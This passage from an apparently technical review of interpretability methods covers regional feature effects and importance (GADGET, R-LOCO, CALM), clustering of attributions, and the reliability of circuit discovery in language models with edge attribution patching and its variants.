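| Risk scores of 3,373 defendants | support vector machine | 4 | 86% |
| 4,601 emails, spam or not | random forest | 5 | 67% |

For bike rentals, the split was between working days, when rentals peaked at rush hour, and other days, when they peaked around midday. This difference was not visible in the average curve.

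The defendants' scores came from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and the model learned to reproduce its high and low ratings. GADGET split the defendants by age and then by number of prior crimes. The predicted risk fell quickly with age and stayed low after 32 for defendants with few prior crimes, but it fell slowly for those with more than four. Ethnicity and gender made a larger difference for older defendants with more prior crimes and for younger ones with fewer. An average over all defendants would understate these differences. The result describes the imitation model and does not establish how COMPAS itself works.

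### Regional importance with R-LOCO

The same idea works for importance scores as well as for GADGET's curves. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) starts from a fault of local Shapley values. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or less, and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. For an example with a negative x₆, the model uses only x₁ and x₂, but x₃ and x₄ usually get nonzero Shapley values too, because the calculation replaces x₆ with values from other examples, some of them positive. IG can also give credit to these unused features. If x₆ is 1 in the baseline and −1 in the input, x₃ affects the output along the first half of the line between them, so its score is half of its change.

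Their method, R-LOCO, applies a global measure, leave-one-covariate-out importance, within regions:

1. Train one model with all the features and one without each feature.
2. For each example, record how much the error rises when each feature is missing. With ten features, this gives ten numbers per example.
3. Cluster the examples by these numbers, so that examples that depend on the same features end up together.
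4. Average the numbers within each cluster. Every example in the cluster gets these averages as its explanation.

A new example gets the scores of the cluster whose members are nearest to it in the original features.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial functions with independent features. The first was the function above, the second had curved effects, and the third contained products of features. For each method, they counted how many of the features in the active part of the formula it ranked at the top. They left out the features that only decide which part is active.

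| Method | Linear | Curved | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO given the correct regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering by the original features | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Leave-one-covariate-out, whole dataset | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The second row shows that most of R-LOCO's errors come from the clustering. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Shapley values, because it treats every feature in the active formula as important. If x₁ is 0.01, it adds only 0.01 to the output, so a method that explains this one prediction can reasonably rank it low.

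Amoukou and Brunel replaced the highest-ranked features with zero and measured the loss of accuracy on two real datasets, about diabetes and Californian house prices. On the diabetes data, accuracy fell most when they replaced the features R-LOCO ranked highest. The same was true of the top three features on the house-price data, but another regional method was slightly better beyond those three. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within each cluster was no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data.

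R-LOCO fails on the sign-flip example. Without x₁, the best prediction for x₁x₂ is 0, which has a squared error of 1, and the same is true without x₂. Every example therefore has the numbers (1, 1), so R-LOCO puts them all in one region. Amoukou and Brunel describe this problem for a similar function, x₂ times the sign of x₁, and suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to each example's numbers. This doesn't separate the regions when x₂ takes both signs. Removing either feature makes the prediction 0, so the signed change equals the output, and examples from different regions with the same output still have identical numbers.

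### Clustering attributions

Grouping examples with similar ordinary attributions takes less computation, because it doesn't require training further models. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) do this in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* with a method they call Global Attribution Mapping. They convert each example's attributions to percentages by dividing the absolute values by their sum. They then measure how much the feature rankings differ between every two examples, giving more weight to the important features. A clustering algorithm sorts the examples into a chosen number of groups and represents each group by its most central example. The result is a short list of typical explanations, each with the number of examples it covers.

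The method worked well on artificial data where feature A determined the class in half of the examples and feature B in the other half. With attributions from LIME, it found one group of 953 examples in which A had 93% of the importance, and another of 1,047 in which B had 95%. When A determined the class in 75% of the examples, the group for A contained 72% of the examples.

The group sizes from IG varied greatly with the baseline. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for a baseline with a neutral prediction, but still got 610 examples for A and 1,390 for B, which matches neither version of the data. The percentages also discard signs. In the sign-flip example, every explanation becomes 50% for x₁ and 50% for x₂, so all examples form one group. Keeping the signs would give two groups, but they would divide the examples by the sign of the output rather than the sign of x₂.

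In a user study, 55 people saw the explanation of a credit model with unnamed features and had to remove the three least important features. In 94% of cases, they picked the features that were pure noise. When 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared the method with an existing one based on LIME, about equal numbers preferred the new method, preferred the existing one, and had no preference.

Spectral relevance analysis, which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described in 2019, applies the same idea to images. It uncovered one of the best-known shortcuts in image classification. The researchers computed an attribution map for every photograph in a class, shrank the maps to the same size, and clustered them with a method that links each map to its most similar neighbours. People then inspected the clusters for unexpected patterns.

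For the class "horse" in the PASCAL VOC photo collection, the maps in some clusters highlighted a corner of the picture instead of the animal. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming the picture's source. The classifier, an older type that is not a deep network, had learned to recognise the tag. It no longer recognised some horses when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a car as a horse when they added one. Accuracy on test photographs had not revealed the problem, because those photographs had the same tags.

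The tag was easy to find because it always appeared in roughly the same place. A shortcut whose position varies between pictures, such as a logo on a saddle, would be harder to detect, since maps that highlight different pixels look dissimilar. One strategy can also appear as several clusters, as the tag did, with one cluster for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

### The number and stability of regions

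Dividing the data into regions gives the reader more curves to study. For the defendants, five features in four regions require 20 curves. For the spam data, Herbinger and colleagues cut the features from 57 to 12 before looking for regions, but five regions still leave 60 curves.

A few regions are enough when an effect switches abruptly, but a gradual change needs more. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead of taking only the two extreme values. The slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which can be anything in that range. Splitting at x₂ = 0 removes 75% of the slope's variance, four equal regions remove 94% and eight remove 98%. No particular number is correct, so the user has to decide how much variation to leave unexplained.

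The choice of split can also be arbitrary. In the original sign-flip example, splitting by either x₁ or x₂ reduces the total heterogeneity to zero, so small differences in the data would determine which split is chosen. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures how often this kind of tree changes. It introduces CALM, a prediction model that finds regions with GADGET's measure of heterogeneity but grows a separate tree for each feature, so that one feature's curve is not split only to reduce another's heterogeneity.

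The researchers trained CALM five times on overlapping parts of 24 datasets. For 71% of the 376 features, all five versions split on the same features in the same order. This figure includes features that no version split, so agreement is probably lower for features that interact. When the same split recurred, its threshold usually changed very little.

Deeper trees made CALM more accurate but harder to read. On regression datasets where XGBoost, a strong tree-based model, was more accurate than a model without interactions, CALM closed a median of 17% of the gap with up to two curves per feature, 37% with up to four and 49% with up to eight. The median number of interactions to keep track of rose from 1.9 to 4.5 and then 9.6.

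Regional curves may still be easier to read than the usual alternative, a heatmap for each pair of features. In a study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about a bike-rental model using CALM's curves and 34% using a main curve with heatmaps. All participants saw the two formats in the same order, so practice may account for part of the difference.

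## Dataset-level attribution inside language models

Researchers also apply integrated gradients (IG) to the components inside a language model to find which ones carry out a task. They score every connection between components on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the strongest connections as a circuit. Since 2025, several studies have tested whether these circuits are reliable.

### Edge attribution patching

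A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input. Each component therefore has a connection, or edge, to every later one. GPT-2 small, which many of these studies use, has about 32,000 edges.

Activation patching measures an edge's importance directly. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a slightly altered one, then repeat the clean run with that edge carrying its value from the altered prompt. The change in the output is the edge's effect. This takes a separate run for each edge on each prompt.

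Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) in 2023. It estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each edge's value by the gradient at the clean prompt. This underestimates the effects of edges when the output is saturated, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Patching*. In 2024 Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov replaced the single gradient with an average of gradients at points between the clean and altered prompts. This version, EAP-IG, uses the altered prompt as its baseline.

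For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = [aᵤ(x) − aᵤ(x′)] · (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵥM(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and altered prompts, and aᵤ is the output of component u, a list of numbers. M is a measure of the model's behaviour, and ∇ᵥM is its gradient with respect to what v receives from u. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. With m = 1, the formula uses only the gradient at the clean prompt and reduces to EAP.

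A typical task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The altered prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice", which removes the reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". The procedure has six steps:

1. Write many pairs of clean and altered prompts, and choose M, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
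2. Run both prompts of each pair and record the output of every component.
3. Run the model on m mixtures of the two prompts' embeddings, and compute the gradients for each mixture.
4. Apply the formula to every edge.
5. Average each edge's scores over all the pairs.
6. Keep the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values, and drop any that lead nowhere.

Researchers test the circuit by running the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit set to its value from the altered prompt. Faithfulness is the change in M that the circuit produces divided by the change that the full model produces, and its ideal value is 1.

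Step 5 takes a signed mean, so an edge that raises M on some prompts and lowers it on others can cancel out and drop from the circuit. Using the root mean square, as Apollo Research did, would prevent this.

### How much circuits change with the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and measure its uncertainty. They first computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP scores, which approximate these effects, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise on top of the real differences between prompts.

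An average can still be reliable despite this spread. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. But step 6 uses a cut-off to turn each edge's average into a yes or no, and a 10% error can change the result for edges near the cut-off.

To see how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts at random with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuit error is the share of prompts for which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Besides IOI, the tasks were subject–verb agreement and "greater-than", where the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1517 to the year 15" with a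 later year.

| Task | Model | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.21 |
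| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.34 share about half of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight rows reaches it.

Other changes to the data mattered less. The average overlap was 0.56 for resampling, 0.79 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. On the remaining two tasks, the three averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, in the same order.

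Circuits were less stable in the Llama models, which have about 1 billion parameters, than in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. But part of the difference may come from circuit size. When they compared different settings on the Instruct model, the circuits had only 3 to 33 edges, and two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 0.56. The high error rates are a more basic problem, because a circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of the prompts has not captured the behaviour, even if it is stable.

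The choice of settings also changed the circuits. For the Instruct model on greater-than, changing both how scores were aggregated and the replacement values for removed edges reduced the circuit from 28 edges to 10, only three of which were in the original. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and obtained 330 circuits for the same task. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them, so the method still narrows the search considerably.

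### CEAP and the weighting of gradients

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the instability to the EAP-IG formula. In ordinary IG, each input feature moves from baseline to input at a constant speed, so the gradients can be weighted equally. An internal activation changes at a varying rate because the layers before it are nonlinear, but EAP-IG still weights the gradients equally.

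In an example adapted from their proof, two edges contribute separately to the output, and the input moves from its baseline to its final value in three equal steps.

| | Change in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | True contribution | EAP-IG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | ⅓, 1, ⅓ | 1, 0, 1 | ⅔ | 10/9 |
| Edge 2 | 1, 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 1 |

Most of edge 1's change happens in the second step, where the output does not respond to it. EAP-IG multiplies edge 1's total change of 5/3 by its average gradient of ⅔ and ranks it first, although edge 2 contributes more. The scores add up to 19/9, but the output changes by only 5/3, so EAP-IG lacks IG's completeness property.

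Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies each gradient by the activation's change during that step and adds up the results:

score = Σₖ (gradient at step k) · (change in activation during step k)

This quantity is called conductance. It gives ⅔ and 1 in the example and takes about as much computation as EAP-IG. The scores add up to the total change in M for any set of edges that together carry everything the output depends on.

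They compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit for each set and measured how much the circuits overlapped. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, or more.

CEAP did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better, though. Wu and colleagues explain that fixing the edges outside a circuit changes the activations inside it, so those activations no longer follow the path used to compute the scores. This affects both methods and can outweigh the benefit of better weights.

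They also explain why a circuit that is faithful on average can have extreme faithfulness scores on individual prompts. Suppose the full model changes M by 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit changes it by 0.21. Faithfulness is then 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. In their experiments, the most extreme values usually came from prompts where the full model's change was close to zero. They recommend summing the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that these prompts do not dominate the average.

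### Different wordings, different circuits

A better formula does not help if the model handles the same task in different ways. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that expressed one task through different sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

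Wu and colleagues tested the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on "The teachers the parent", which also needs a verb that agrees in number with its subject. The circuits for the two prompts had 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the incorrect ones. The correct forms were still 7 points ahead with that prompt's own circuit, but 22 points behind with the circuit from the first prompt.

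Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, which seems to conflict with these results, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and their paraphrasing test did not include subject–verb agreement. An average can be stable without describing any single prompt. If half the prompts use one circuit and half use another, every large sample will give roughly the same mixture of the two.

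Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. They also found that sparse models, which are trained to have mostly zero weights and tend to have smaller circuits, do not use one circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the average overlap between the circuits for different templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. On a task about "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both.

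Spectral Circuit Analysis, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in November 2026, is meant to find circuits that do not depend on a prompt's wording. It does not require altered prompts. For each of 100 examples, it averages the model's weight gradients over five paraphrases. It then looks for directions that these averages share across examples, and ranks attention heads and MLP weights by how much they contribute to those directions.

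On GPT-2 small, the method's rankings of attention heads were about as good as those of EAP-IG. For IOI, nine or ten of its top ten heads belonged to a circuit of 26 heads that earlier researchers had found by hand. The evidence for greater stability is weaker, because the main experiments measure the quality of the rankings and not whether new prompts produce the same circuit. The tests also cover only two small models. In Pythia-160M, the components that the method selected for IOI and for a task about coloured objects had almost no effect on those tasks.

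### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be stable and still reveal little about the task if the same components matter for everything the model does. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested for this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

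They chose each task's circuit by vote rather than by averaging scores. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of the model's components, and the circuit kept those selected for at least half the prompts. Consistency is the fraction of the components selected for a single prompt that are in the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on 200 other prompts. The specificity gap is the drop from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

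They did this for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and for individual neurons within the MLP blocks. They repeated everything with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradients in EAP with a different signal.

| Unit | Method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
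| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Components were consistent across prompts but not specific to a task, since removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neurons were specific to their task, but few recurred from prompt to prompt. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear for 85% of prompts instead of 50%, consistency fell to practically zero.

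MLP blocks explain much of this pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks' circuits were MLP blocks. These blocks may do general work that every task needs, in which case a high average score for one is correct but reveals little about a particular task. Each block also contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks may use different ones.

The component circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

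### AND, OR and ADDER gates in circuits

The scores so far rate each edge separately, but components can also act together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to describe how several edges can combine at one component. The AND and OR gates work as in earlier sections, and ADDER is the AVERAGE function without the division by two.

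Patching can run in two directions. Noising starts from the clean prompt and gives one edge its value from the altered prompt. Denoising starts from the altered prompt and gives one edge its clean value. If the clean prompt turns both inputs of a gate on and the altered prompt turns both off, noising starts at (1, 1) and denoising at (0, 0):

| Gate | Noising: fall from turning one input off | Denoising: rise from turning one input on | Fall minus rise |
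|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising is occlusion applied to edges, so it gives each input of an OR gate a score of 0 at (1, 1). It therefore finds only AND and ADDER gates, while denoising finds OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues run both and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

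The last column is the pairwise interaction formula, so for two inputs the combination measures exactly what IG leaves out. With more inputs, it gives the sum of all the interactions that involve the edge, without showing what the edge interacts with. The signs of the changes also matter, because a method that considers only their size would label XOR as an ADDER. In XOR, turning one input off from (1, 1) raises the output by 1, as does turning one on from (0, 0).

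Gradients show the same pattern. At the clean prompt, the gradient for each input is 1 in an AND gate but 0 in an OR gate, so EAP misses OR gates when it uses those gradients. EAP-IG would give AND and OR equal scores, as ordinary IG does, so in principle it can find both kinds of gate but cannot tell them apart. Chen and colleagues tested only plain EAP.

OR gates can also make circuits unstable. A search that tests edges one at a time finds that the first input of an OR gate is unnecessary and removes it. The second input is then essential, so the search keeps it. If the search tested the second input first, it would keep the first input instead.

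Chen and colleagues added denoising to three existing methods: EAP, ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, and EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep. They tested the combined methods on GPT-2 small, using IOI, greater-than and grammatical agreement tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the circuits found with both noising and denoising damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found with noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuits left fewer backup paths behind. The difference was largest for EAP.

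The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two circuits differed fell by about 22 for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for EdgePruning.

Combining noising and denoising did not make circuits more faithful. One input of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the output, so a circuit found by noising alone can be faithful while missing the alternatives. Finding the alternatives matters most to someone who wants to switch a behaviour off, because a backup path could keep it going.

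To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges that led into the same component. For AND edges, removing one had about the same effect as removing two. For OR edges, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER edges, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The labels also made sense in the IOI circuit, where AND gates typically joined heads with different functions and OR gates joined heads with the same function. But the labels depend on both directions selecting about the same number of edges. If noising selects many more, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising list and be mislabeled AND.

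### Local and averaged scores for sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to one recognisable topic or kind of word, which makes them convenient units for attribution.

These features do not remove the trade-off between consistency and specificity. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of them in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

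In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then compared the SHAP values for each classifier's output on single sentences with the averages over the dataset.

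To measure a feature's actual effect, they set it to zero and recorded the change in the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for 100 sentences, using the features that ranked in the top 20 by either the local or the averaged score. The table shows the rank correlation between scores and effects, which is negative if the order tends to be reversed. Importance compares only the sizes of scores and effects, while direction also includes their signs.

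| Classifier | Features compared | Importance, local | Importance, averaged | Direction, local | Direction, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear | active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | all | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network | active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, averaged scores did about as well as local scores on importance for the linear classifier and significantly better for the neural network. Local scores look much better when the comparison includes all the features, because many features with high average scores are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect.

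The local scores kept their advantage in direction under this control, but their correlations were still weak, at 0.14 and 0.09. Most of the gap comes from the averaged scores, which tended to give the wrong direction.

Averaging the SHAP values may explain this. As with expected gradients, positive and negative scores nearly cancel in the signed mean if the explained sentences and SHAP's reference sentences come from similar text, so the sign of what remains is largely due to chance. A separate test of 116 features supports this explanation. The linear classifier's weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects, while the averaged SHAP values correlated at −0.05.

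Another limitation is that the SHAP values describe the classifiers, while the measured effects concern the language model. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review without influencing which word the model predicts next.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the attributions on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.52.
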